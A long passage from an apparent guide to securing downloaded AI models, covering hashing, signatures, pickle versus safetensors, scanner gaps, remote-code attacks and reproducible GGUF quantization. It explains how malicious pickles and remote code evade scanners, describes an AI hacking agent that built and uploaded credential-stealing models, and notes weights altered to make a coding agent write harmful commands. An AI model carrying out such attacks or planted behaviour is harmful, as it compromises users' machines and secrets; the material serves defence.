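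A model's layers are usually scattered around the GPU's memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of hashing them. Copying all the layers into one block first is simple, but needs as much extra memory as the model itself, or 8.6 gigabytes for GPT2-XL. Hashing each layer separately needs only 54 megabytes and shows which layer has changed, but it is slow for models with many layers. The third method hashes the layers where they are, using a table of their addresses. It also needs 54 megabytes and was usually the fastest.

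Sentry can also use a lattice hash, which adds the block hashes together instead of pairing them:

L = h(1, *M*<sub>1</sub>) + h(2, *M*<sub>2</sub>) + … + h(*k*, *M*<sub>k</sub>), modulo *q*.

Here *M*<sub>1</sub> to *M*<sub>k</sub> are the blocks, h is a hash function, and "modulo *q*" means the remainder after division by *q*. Each block's number goes into its hash so that an attacker can't rearrange the blocks without changing the total. Suppose *q* is 16 and three blocks have the hashes 5, 9 and 7, which add up to 21, so L is 5. If the third block changes and its new hash is 2, the software subtracts 7 from L and adds 2 to get 0, without rehashing the other blocks. The real version uses long lists of 16-bit numbers. The method suits models that change a little at a time, as in fine-tuning.

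With the third method, Sentry's Merkle tree was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the conventional check. The gain was largest with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, Sentry was at most 30 times as fast on the same card, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. The conventional check also hashed the model in one sequence, whereas the OMS library can hash large files in parallel, so Sentry's practical advantage may be smaller. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, and Qwen3.8-27B takes up more than six times as much space.

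Sentry also runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs. Users can't compare its hashes with the SHA-256 hashes on a hub's page because it builds them differently, so the developer would have to sign a Sentry hash. The software would have to check the tokenizer and settings separately, since Sentry's model hash covers only the weights in GPU memory.

### Signing before software enforces it

Signatures offer little protection if almost nobody checks them, because an attacker can leave the signature out. Problems with unchecked signatures also tend to go unnoticed. Maven Central requires signatures, yet more than a quarter of those from 2023 were invalid, almost always because of a problem with the public key, such as an expired or missing key. Developers would presumably have fixed these problems if installation software had routinely rejected bad signatures.

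Supporters of early signing, such as CoSAI, argue that signatures speed up the response to an incident and help investigators find its cause. Suppose the research group's Granite model starts behaving strangely, and the group checks its signature for the first time. If the check fails, the files have changed since IBM signed them, so the group should examine its own disk, its mirror and the hub. If it passes, the group can largely rule those out and ask whether the problem began at IBM. The check is useful even though the group's software never enforced the signature, but only if IBM signed the model before the attack.

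A few careful users can also protect the others. If one user in a thousand checks a model's signature and 10,000 people download an altered version, the chance that nobody checks it is about 1 in 22,000. With 200 downloads, which is more than most repositories ever get, the chance is 82%. Early signing therefore helps most with popular models, and even then some people will run the altered version before anyone reports it.

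Developers have a reason to sign models now, even without enforcement, because software can't refuse unsigned models while most models are unsigned. Developers who start signing also tend to continue. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that, outside Maven, once a project had signed one release, its later releases were about 40 times as likely to be signed as the average release.

A hub could speed up the adoption of signatures by requiring them on its most popular models. On Hugging Face, a rule for the top 1.5% of model repositories, or roughly 45,000, would cover nearly all downloads. Many of these repositories probably contain conversions by third parties, who would have to sign in their own names. The original developer's signature doesn't cover a quantized file, a problem that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls a verifiability gap.

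Maven's experience suggests that a signing requirement alone would produce many broken signatures. Docker Hub's signing tool prevents this by checking each signature as the developer creates it, and all of Docker Hub's signatures in the 2024 comparison were valid. CoSAI wants model hubs to verify signatures after upload, and suggests they could reject models with invalid signatures or files the signature doesn't cover.

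## Files that cannot run code: safetensors in place of pickle

A signature identifies who approved a file, but it doesn't limit what the file can do when a program opens it, which depends largely on the file's format. A file is safe to load if opening it can only put data into memory, not run code chosen by the file's maker. It is authentic if it is the file the developer released. Neither property implies the other. The weights of EsperBERTo-small come in a pickle, a format that can run code, yet the file may well be exactly what julien-c uploaded and do no harm. If Mithril had saved PoisonGPT in a format that can't run code, the model would still have produced the false claim that Yuri Gagarin went to the moon.

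### How loading a pickle runs code

Pickle can store nearly every kind of Python object. It saves a series of short instructions for rebuilding each object, which Python carries out in order. Some instructions fetch a function by name and call it, because many objects can't be rebuilt any other way. PyTorch, the library most developers use to train models, relies on these calls to turn stored numbers back into tensors, the grids of numbers that make up a model's weights.

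Whoever writes the file chooses the function. The following text is a complete pickle:

```
cbuiltins
print
(S'hello'
tR.
```

The letter `c` fetches a function, here Python's `print`. The bracket marks the start of the function's arguments, `S` adds the word "hello", and `t` groups the arguments. `R` calls the function, and the full stop ends the file. Loading this file prints "hello" and does not produce a model.

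An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs system commands, and could add the instructions for a genuine model after it. The model would load and answer questions normally, so the user would have no reason to suspect anything. The attacker's code would run with the user's permissions, which usually let it read saved passwords and access tokens.

Pickle files can run code by design, and Python's documentation warns people to load them only from sources they trust. ReversingLabs points out that this advice is hard to reconcile with a hub whose purpose is to let strangers share models.

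### The safetensors layout, byte by byte

Nicolas Patry developed safetensors at Hugging Face to replace pickle with a format that holds no instructions. Hugging Face's documentation for the library, *Crate safetensors*, describes a file with three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is JSON, a common text format for labelled data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the weights as raw numbers.

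A file with a single tensor called "w", holding the two weights 1 and 2, takes up 72 bytes.

| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | `38 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 56 bytes long |
| 9–64 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}` and two spaces | "w" is a row of two 32-bit numbers in the first eight bytes of the data |
| 65–72 | `00 00 80 3F 00 00 00 40` | The weights 1 and 2 |

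The first and third rows are in hexadecimal, where 38 means 56, and the least significant byte of each number comes first. The two offsets are measured from the end of the header. The tensor starts at byte 0 and stops just before byte 8. To read "w", a program copies those eight bytes and treats them as two numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the file's maker cannot specify one to run.

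The library checks that the description fits the data. For example, two four-byte numbers need eight bytes, so the tensor's start and end offsets must be eight bytes apart. The first tensor must begin where the data begins, each later one must begin where the previous one ended, and the last must finish at the end of the file. These rules exclude gaps, overlaps and leftover bytes. Leftover bytes are a risk because attackers have hidden a Windows trojan after the weights in GGUF files, as Düzgün (2026) found in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

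The header has to start with a curly bracket and can't repeat a tensor's name. It also can't exceed 100 megabytes, so that a hostile file can't tie up a computer with an enormous header. Developers can add notes under the name `__metadata__`, but only as text.

A simple format needs little code to read it, which leaves fewer places for a mistake that could let an attacker in. Hugging Face puts its safetensors library at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format for scientific data that some AI software uses. Safetensors files also load faster, which gave developers a reason to switch even if they had never worried about pickle's security. BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022, took 10 minutes to load onto eight graphics processors from ordinary PyTorch files and 45 seconds from safetensors. In April 2026 the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, according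 to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model*.

### What the 2023 audit found

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the image-model developer Stability AI ordered an outside review of safetensors before making it a default. Two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week on the library in March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) lists ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high severity. According to the sponsors' summary, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the reviewers found no critical flaw that would let a safetensors file run code.

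The auditors did find ways to make one file act as two different models. At the time, the library checked that each tensor followed the one before, but not that the last tensor ended at the end of the file. An attacker could therefore append a second model in another format, such as Keras. Some programs would read the file as safetensors and load the first model, while others would read it as Keras and load the second. The auditors demonstrated this kind of trick with their own report, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive containing four sample files.

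Repeated names in the header caused a similar problem. Hugging Face's library rejected a header with two entries for "w", but Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. Two programs built on those readers could load different weights from the same file, so two colleagues with matching SHA-256 hashes could still run different models.

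Another medium-severity finding was that the library multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking whether the result was too big to store. A 64-bit counter returns to zero when it reaches 2<sup>64</sup>, so a tensor with 2<sup>32</sup> rows and 2<sup>32</sup> columns would appear to have no elements and need no data. A file that exploited this could pass the checks and crash the program later, but a crash doesn't give the attacker control of the machine. The library is written in Rust, a language designed to stop programs from reading or writing memory they shouldn't, and the auditors rated its memory safety as strong.

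Hugging Face closed the gap at the end of the file and tightened the written specification. It now prohibits repeated names in its documentation, but warns there that some programs that read the files may not follow the rule. The research group therefore gets the full protection only from software that uses the official library, and a program with its own safetensors reader needs a separate check. Hugging Face has not adopted the auditors' suggestions to replace JSON with a stricter format and to begin each file with an identifying mark and a version number.

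Trail of Bits reviewed the library for only a week and cautioned that its list of findings might not be complete. The library's tests exercised more than 87% of its lines but included few deliberately malformed files. Hugging Face has also added new number types since the review. The format's design is a stronger argument for it than the review, because a pickle reader allows an attack even when it works as intended, while a safetensors reader might allow one if it has a bug.

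### Scanners

Many older models exist only as pickles, so hubs scan them for malicious code. Hugging Face uses Picklescan, which it developed with Microsoft. The tool reads a pickle's instructions without executing them and checks the functions they reference against a list of dangerous ones. This list is never complete, and researchers at Checkmarx found functions that could run code but that Picklescan did not flag.

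ReversingLabs found another weakness in January 2025, when it discovered two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had missed. Their pickle files were damaged partway through. Picklescan checked that a file was well formed before looking for dangerous functions, so a damaged file produced an error but no warning. Python's loader runs each instruction as it reaches it, without first checking that the file is well formed, so it ran the malicious code before reaching the damage.

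ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless pickles that wrote a line of text to a new file. One was intact and the other had a single wrong byte near the end. Picklescan flagged only the intact one, but loading either pickle created the file. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI. The two malicious models were probably an experiment, since they didn't imitate any known model and used a type of compression that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open. Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report and changed Picklescan to examine damaged files.

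Scanners have continued to miss malicious pickles. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described a pickle that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. It had been on the hub for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner there had either reported no issue or not yet finished. Checking the file's size would have exposed it, because 10.2 kilobytes can hold only about 5,000 weights at 16 bits each, and the smallest Qwen2 language model has about half a billion.

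Scanner coverage also varies by format. Promptfoo described a demonstration file that could write files and run Python code. The file was in TFLite, a format for phones and other small devices. Three of the hub's scanners reported no issue, and two others didn't support the format. Promptfoo sells a competing scanner, but the gap it describes is plausible. A clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe, since the scanner may have missed the attack or not checked for it.

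### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch's restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, takes the opposite approach and permits only the functions on a short list, mostly those that rebuild tensors and simple data. The pickle that prints "hello" would produce an error. This method is sounder than Picklescan's because it blocks even functions that nobody has thought about. PyTorch made the mode its default in version 2.6, released in January 2025.

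In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a vulnerability in the restricted mode, CVE-2025-32434. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a specially prepared file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. Version 2.6 had already fixed the flaw, so it mainly endangered people on older versions who had followed security advice and turned the mode on by hand to open untrusted pickles safely. Transformers later stopped opening pickled weights with PyTorch versions older than 2.6, but it continued to open safetensors files.

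Restricted loading still interprets instructions from the file, so its developers have to ensure that no permitted combination of them does harm. A safetensors reader doesn't have that problem. The research group should therefore use safetensors where it has a choice, and open an old pickle only in restricted mode on a current version of PyTorch.

Transformers makes much the same choice, but if a repository has no safetensors file, it falls back to a pickle. An attacker who controls the repository could force the fallback by deleting the safetensors file. Setting `use_safetensors=True` makes the library stop with an error instead.

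### Code beside the weights

Safetensors doesn't restrict Python code in the same repository. The `auto_map` entry in config.json can direct Transformers to that code when it builds the model. The library normally runs the code only if the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`. Honest developers use this feature to release architectures that Transformers doesn't yet support. But the code can do anything the user can, and it runs before the library reads any weights, so using safetensors for the weights doesn't prevent this. The fake Privacy Filter also kept its malware in a Python script, although it relied on people running the script themselves.

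In September 2026 someone began uploading fake Qwen2 models that exploited remote code. Antipov (2026) reported in a Russian news story, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, that Pluto Security had found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The uploader presented them as small models for testing and targeted people who use Xinference and GPUStack to run models on their own servers.

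The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Its script installed a program that used the victim's hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The miner was disguised as a Linux system process, restarted itself if stopped, and removed rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the machine, and a later one could break out of a container and take over its host server.

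Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face's automated checks raised no alarm. The scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed what the Python code would do. Hugging Face had blocked the main repository by the time Antipov's story appeared, but a copy under the account htt0118 was still available.

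The number of infected machines is unknown and was probably far below the number of downloads. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Pluto Security saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

The attack needed only a user willing to run a stranger's code, and didn't exploit any flaw in the software. Transformers has had its own code for Qwen2 since early 2024, so a supposed Qwen2 model that requires `trust_remote_code=True` is suspicious, whichever account it comes from.

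If a model needs remote code, someone in the group should read the Python files and pin the commit they read. That pin may not cover all the code, because `auto_map` can point to a different repository. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, to pin the code there. Whoever reads the files should also look for commands that download more code, which pinning doesn't cover.

### An AI agent that published malicious models

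On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Nobody has identified the person directing it.

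The repository contained three ways to run the attacker's code: remote code through `auto_map`, two malicious pickles, and the chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. Once running, the code collected passwords and access tokens from the machine and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. The upload would have looked like ordinary Hugging Face traffic, so a company that blocked only unfamiliar websites would not have stopped it.

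Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine and published its own API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, released mistral-7b-utterance, which contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Two of the three methods would have failed on an up-to-date machine. PyTorch 2.6 or later blocks the pickles by default, and Transformers runs chat templates in a sandbox, which limits what they can do, though some other programs that serve models don't. Remote code would have worked on any machine whose user had allowed it, with or without a pickle. As pickles become harder to exploit, attackers will probably rely more on remote code, and the fake Qwen2 repositories show that people will still run it.

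Turning off remote code doesn't always stop code from running when a model loads. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a malicious configuration file run code during a routine load even with `trust_remote_code=False`. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) notes that organizations use this setting to examine unfamiliar models safely. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026). A month later, Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reported three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models.

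Safetensors weights would not have protected anyone from these flaws, because the attacks came through other files in the repository. The research group can reduce the damage by first loading an unfamiliar model in a container with no passwords, tokens or internet connection. It should also keep Transformers up to date.

### Altered weights in a valid file

Suppose an attacker changes the first weight in the 72-byte file from 1 to 1.5. This changes one byte, from `80` to `C0`. The header still describes two 32-bit numbers, the offsets still fit, and the file length is unchanged. The library loads the file without an error because it has no record of what the weight should be. It even loads values that aren't ordinary numbers, such as infinity.

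Mithril's edit to GPT-J-6B was the same kind of change on a larger scale. A malware scanner would find nothing wrong with either file. An attacker could also write a well-known developer's name in the `__metadata__` entry, because the library checks only that the value is text. To detect the altered weight, the group needs the original file's hash or a signature from the developer.

The safetensors format protects the computer only while the file is loading. The model in the file can still cause code to run later if a coding agent uses it, because the agent carries out commands that the model writes. Someone who altered the weights could train the model to write a harmful command in certain situations.

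### The conversion service

Hugging Face ran a free service that converted older models from pickle to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of any public model's repository, not only their own. The service loaded the pickle, saved the weights as safetensors and proposed the new file to the repository's owner in a pull request from an official account called SFconvertbot.

The service had to open the pickle to convert it, and did so without PyTorch's restricted mode. Dahlgren and colleagues had flagged this problem in the conversion script in 2023. They left its severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its hub, or with what protection.

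In *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024), HiddenLayer researchers showed that the danger was real by submitting a pickle containing their own code to the live conversion service. The code ran, and they received a web request from the machine that hosted the service. The service refused a conversion if the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%, but this check was part of the same program that ran the researchers' code, so their code could switch it off.

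The service held SFconvertbot's access token, and anyone who stole it could have sent altered models to any repository on the hub in the official bot's name. An attacker could also have made the service alter every model that other people converted afterwards. HiddenLayer didn't take the token, and it tested the second attack only on its own imitation of the service. It warned Hugging Face before publishing.

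Owners had little reason to refuse the bot's requests, which looked like a security improvement from the hub itself. SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer looked at each company's ten most downloaded models and found that those with an accepted conversion together had more than 16 million downloads in a month. It found no altered models, but it couldn't rule out that someone had exploited the weakness earlier.

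If a developer accepted a bad conversion, the new file would sit in the developer's own repository. The badge, `hf cache verify` and a pin on the latest commit would be no more help than after an account hijacking. The developer's earlier hash or signature would cover only the pickle. If the developer then signed the whole repository, a valid signature would cover weights that the developer had never checked.

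Developers can avoid this by converting their own models on their own machines. Downloaders can check a conversion afterwards, because changing the format from pickle to safetensors should leave every weight unchanged. They would find the original pickle in the repository's history, load it in restricted mode on an isolated machine, and compare each tensor with the one of the same name in the safetensors file. A few names may be missing from the new file, because converters often store a tensor only once when two parts of the model share it. But if any weight has a different value, the file is not a faithful conversion.

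## Faithful copies: why a signature on the original does not cover a quantized file

An exact comparison of weights can expose a bad safetensors conversion, but it doesn't work for a quantized file, because quantization changes almost every weight by design. If the research group's graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, the group might look for a 4-bit GGUF version of Qwen3.8-27B, which takes about 17 gigabytes. Neither Qwen's hashes nor a signature over the original will match the smaller file, even if the conversion was done honestly.

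Qwen3.8-27B came out in August 2026, and by late that month the hub listed 860 quantized versions of it, according to the page for one of them, VIDraft's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8*. In a post on the hub, *we quantized Qwen3.8-27B and compared it with community GGUFs*, one team reported making 16 versions on release day, ranging from 8.5 to 28.9 gigabytes.

### Faithfulness and authorship

A quantized file is a faithful derivation if it is exactly what the stated conversion produces from the stated original. A signature on the file can establish only its authorship, meaning who made or approved it.

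Someone could change one fact in a Granite model that IBM has signed, quantize the result and validly sign the GGUF file with their own login. IBM's signature can't expose the change, because it covers the original weights and nothing links the GGUF file to them.

tinnlab's *Qwen3.5-9B-GGUF* is unusually careful about this distinction. The repository holds an exact copy of a file that Unsloth quantized, and its model card shows how to compare the copy's hash with Unsloth's. The card adds that a match doesn't establish that Unsloth converted Qwen's weights faithfully. The hash connects tinnlab to Unsloth, and users have to take the step from Qwen to Unsloth on trust.

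To check that step, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Software developers already do this with ordinary programs and call it reproducible builds. More than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, are byte-for-byte identical when the project rebuilds them. Liu and Tsai's *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, from October 2026, tests whether the same approach works for GGUF files.

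### What a rebuilder needs

Quantization stores weights in blocks. For example, a block might contain the four weights 0.11, −0.32, 0.48 and 0.70. With a scale of 0.1, the file can store them as the small whole numbers 1, −3, 5 and 7. A program that runs the model multiplies these numbers by the scale and gets 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The quantization program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one that gives the smallest error.

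The result depends on more than the weights, so a rebuilder has to match five inputs.

| Input | What it is | Where a rebuilder can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | The model at full precision, usually 16 bits | The developer's repository, or a 16-bit GGUF file from the publisher |
| Recipe | The number format for each tensor | The header of the finished file |
| Importance matrix, or imatrix | Statistics on which weights matter most, from running the model on sample text | The publisher's repository, if the publisher uploaded it |
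| Other contents | Tokenizer, chat template, descriptive data | The finished file |
| Build environment | Version of the quantization program, compiler and its settings, type of processor | No field in the file, though some model cards give the version |

The usual program is llama.cpp, open-source software for making and running GGUF files. Publishers typically label a file with the name of one of llama.cpp's presets, such as Q4_K_M. Many override the preset for particular tensors, so two files with the same label can be quantized differently.

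Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. They read one file header from each of the other 198, which came from 61 publishers, and searched every model card. No repository recorded enough to meet Liu and Tsai's requirements for a bit-for-bit rebuild. In 148, only the record of the build environment was missing. The other 50 also lacked the original weights, the imatrix or both.

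The result of zero out of 198 overstates the problem, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file's header could have met the requirement. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp version, 18 of them from two publishers with standard templates, but no card gave the compiler or the type of processor. The figure measures what publishers disclose, and a rebuilder can also guess the environment. If a rebuild in the guessed environment produces the published hash, the match is as good as one based on a written record.

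### Seven files out of eight

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, which held three Qwen3.5 models and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They chose a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each model. The publisher of all four repositories, bartowski, had uploaded a full-precision GGUF file and the imatrix for each model and had named the llama.cpp version. Liu and Tsai compared the weights tensor by tensor on an x86 machine (the processor type in most desktop computers and servers) and on an arm64 machine (a recent Apple computer).

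| Information used | x86 | arm64, default settings | arm64, one compiler setting changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card and the files it points to | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe for each tensor | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Reproducing the files depended mostly on having the recipe. For the three Qwen3.5 models, the standard preset gave between 75 and 100 tensors a different format from the one bartowski had chosen. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 quantized versions that bartowski offered of the smallest model. They matched none using the preset names alone, but all 23 on x86 using the recipes.

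Copying the recipe from the suspect file requires only limited trust in that file, because the recipe is just a few hundred labels that set how many bits each tensor gets. A dishonest publisher could use it to make the model worse by storing important tensors too coarsely, but probably couldn't use it to plant a chosen false fact.

The compiler setting mattered only on arm64, because it was already correct in the x86 version of llama.cpp. The two other failures on arm64 were harmless. Each involved one tensor with blocks of zeros, which the two processors store as different codes for zero. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct file failed everywhere. Its older version of llama.cpp is compiled for the exact processor it is built on, and none of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried matched more than 170 of the file's 339 tensors.

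They got further with two other models. Both files they tried for IBM's granite-4.2-3b matched on x86 once they had the recipe. For a small Qwen2.5 model, they also repeated the step before quantization, converting Qwen's safetensors files to the publisher's 16-bit GGUF, and got identical bytes. A rebuilder can therefore sometimes trace a quantized file back to the files that the developer released.

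The imatrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai had the same model, sample text and llama.cpp version as bartowski, but none of the 186 entries they computed matched bartowski's exactly. The typical difference was about five parts in 100,000, yet quantizing with the new imatrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Anyone rebuilding the file therefore needs the publisher's own imatrix, and can't easily tell whether the publisher chose it honestly.

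A publisher can avoid that problem by not using an imatrix. munimentai's *Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF* does this, and records the exact versions of Qwen's repository and llama.cpp, the commands and the final hash. The publisher reports that rebuilding the file from scratch gave an identical result, but that two builds differed when the versions of some supporting Python packages were not fixed. The commands on the page install those packages from llama.cpp's general list rather than munimentai's list of fixed versions, so an outsider who follows them exactly may still get a different file.

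### Why honest rebuilds differ

Computers round the results of arithmetic, and when they round can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23. The product is 1.2321. If the machine rounds it to 1.23 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it does both operations in one step and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0021.

Many processors can multiply and add in a single step, called a fused multiply-add, and the compiler determines whether a program uses it. This can change the rounding slightly. When two scales for a block are almost equally good, that small difference can determine which one the quantization program picks, and a different scale can change the codes of the weights in that block.

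llama.cpp produced the same file every time Liu and Tsai ran it on a single machine, but three of the four formats they compared differed between the two machines. Turning off the fused step, with the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off`, made all four identical. This did not measurably worsen how well the one model they tested predicted text. In July 2026, a developer proposed making this the default for llama.cpp's quantization code, but the project had not adopted it by September.

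### How much tampering the difference could hide

Honest rebuilds don't always match, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, and an attacker can pass off some changes as differences between machines. Liu and Tsai measured how many changes an attacker could hide this way, using a 4-bit version of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights.

The researchers counted the weights that differed from a reference build by more than a tenth of the standard deviation in their tensor. Between untampered builds, up to 0.19% of the weights differed by that much. A checker who doesn't know the publisher's build environment has to accept that many differences, so an attacker could change about two million weights at random without being noticed. If the checker knows the environment but can't recreate it, the number falls to about 200,000.

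A real attacker would not choose weights at random. Liu and Tsai edited only the row of numbers that represents one word in the model's vocabulary, in steps too small for their test to count. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A second edit changed the model's answer to a factual question, and a third did not change the output. None of their statistical tests detected the edits. The experiment supports their conclusion that verification has to rest on an exact match.

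### A signed manifest and independent rebuilders

Liu and Tsai propose that the publisher of a quantized file sign a manifest that lists the inputs to the conversion: the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the hash of the imatrix, the build environment and the other contents. An OMS manifest lists only the files in a release, so it can't connect a quantized file to its source.

Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. The research group could look up those results instead of rebuilding a 27-billion-weight model itself. If the settings allow only one correct output, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file. Somebody would have to investigate each reported mismatch, because a rebuilder could make a mistake or lie. But the publisher couldn't quietly remove the report.

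Rebuilding only a random sample of the file would be cheaper, but it works badly against small changes. If *m* of a file's *N* blocks are altered and the rebuilder checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* ≥ 1 − e<sup>−*km*/*N*</sup>.

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 blocks have been altered, the rebuilder has to check about 810,000 randomly chosen blocks, or 3% of the file, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one block has been altered, the rebuilder has to check 95% of the file for the same chance. Sampling doesn't save much downloading either, because the rebuilder needs the whole original to confirm that its weights match their signed hash.

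Software for most of this already exists. Sigstore has a public log, and a tool called ggufpacker records the inputs to a conversion so that other machines can repeat it. But Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp running on CPUs, with Qwen models of up to 14 billion weights and one Granite model. Methods that quantize on GPUs may not give repeatable results. For those methods, Liu and Tsai suggest using secure hardware that signs a record of which program ran on which inputs. The trial files also came from a publisher that discloses more than most, so results would probably have been worse for randomly chosen repositories.

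Rebuilding the file also can't expose a malicious original. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) shows that an attacker can prepare a model that misbehaves only after a faithful GGUF conversion.

### The Mir2k repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. Two belonged to Mir2k, a new account that offered "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. By the next day the two had 1,488 and 458 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models expected to come out soon.

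The account Mir2k changed its files after people had begun downloading them. According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), it uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November, each with an ordinary chat template and a hidden Windows trojan. On 26 November it replaced the templates with malicious ones that could set off the trojan. Hugging Face had disabled the repositories by 29 November.

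Pinning an early commit would have helped only in part. It would have kept the harmless template, but the trojan was already in the file.

Users would have learned even less from a signature. Mir2k could have signed both versions with the same login, and both signatures would have passed verification, correctly showing that the files came from Mir2k.

Rebuilding could have exposed the first upload, since a clean conversion doesn't add a trojan. But the rebuilder would have had to compare the whole file. In their trial, Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors, because llama.cpp writes details of the publisher's folders into the metadata when there is an imatrix. That comparison could have missed the trojan and the template in Mir2k's files, since both were outside the tensors. A rebuilder would also have needed the uncensored weights at full precision, since Qwen's originals would not have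 produced these files.

Düzgün found five malicious repositories out of the 226,310 GGUF repositories on the hub at the time (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), or about one in 45,000. But the scan looked for malicious templates and hidden data, so it would not have detected a model with altered weights, like PoisonGPT.

### Comparing weights to establish descent

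Even when nobody can rebuild a file, its weights may show where it came from. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test for whether two models descend from the same trained weights. The test doesn't require training data or running either model.

Language models are mostly made of residual blocks, which add a correction to the signal that passes through them. Thakur and Khoury take the matrix that carries the signal into a block's correction and the one that carries it out, and multiply them to get a square matrix *M*. In trained models generally, *M* has a large component along the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They subtract this shared part:

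*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*,

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal, *d* is the number of rows and *I* is the identity matrix. If the rows of *M* are (3, 1) and (0, 1), the diagonal adds up to 4, so they subtract 2 from each diagonal entry and get (1, 1) and (0, −1). The remainder is distinctive to one training history. The test compares the remainders of two models block by block and averages the results. Related models score near 1 and independent ones near 0.

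The test perfectly separated 21 related pairs of small GPT-2 models from 24 unrelated pairs. The related models included some that Thakur and Khoury had retrained, pruned or quantized to 8 or 6 bits. The unrelated ones included models trained from scratch to imitate another model's answers. The test also correctly sorted ten public models with the LLaMA-2 architecture into three related to LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated.

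The research group could use such a test on an impostor repository that claims to hold Qwen3.8-27B but actually holds another model of the same shape. The test can't compare models that differ in width or number of layers. It also doesn't help against a tampered re-upload, because it is meant to recognize a model's descendants even when their weights have changed. PoisonGPT, for example, would almost certainly count as a relative of GPT-J-6B. The score is the same whichever model is compared with the other, so it can't show which came first.

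A more direct method is to convert the quantized codes back into ordinary numbers and check that each is close to the original weight. This would expose large edits, but Liu and Tsai's change to a single word could pass because its steps were so small. Anyone who has downloaded the original for this comparison could also quantize it themselves.

### Quantizing the original, or using the developer's version

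Quantizing the original is the better choice for a group with enough disk space. The group first checks the original files, with IBM's signature for a Granite model or with hashes from both of Qwen's hubs for a Qwen model. It then runs two llama.cpp commands, much as Qwen describes in its own documentation:

```
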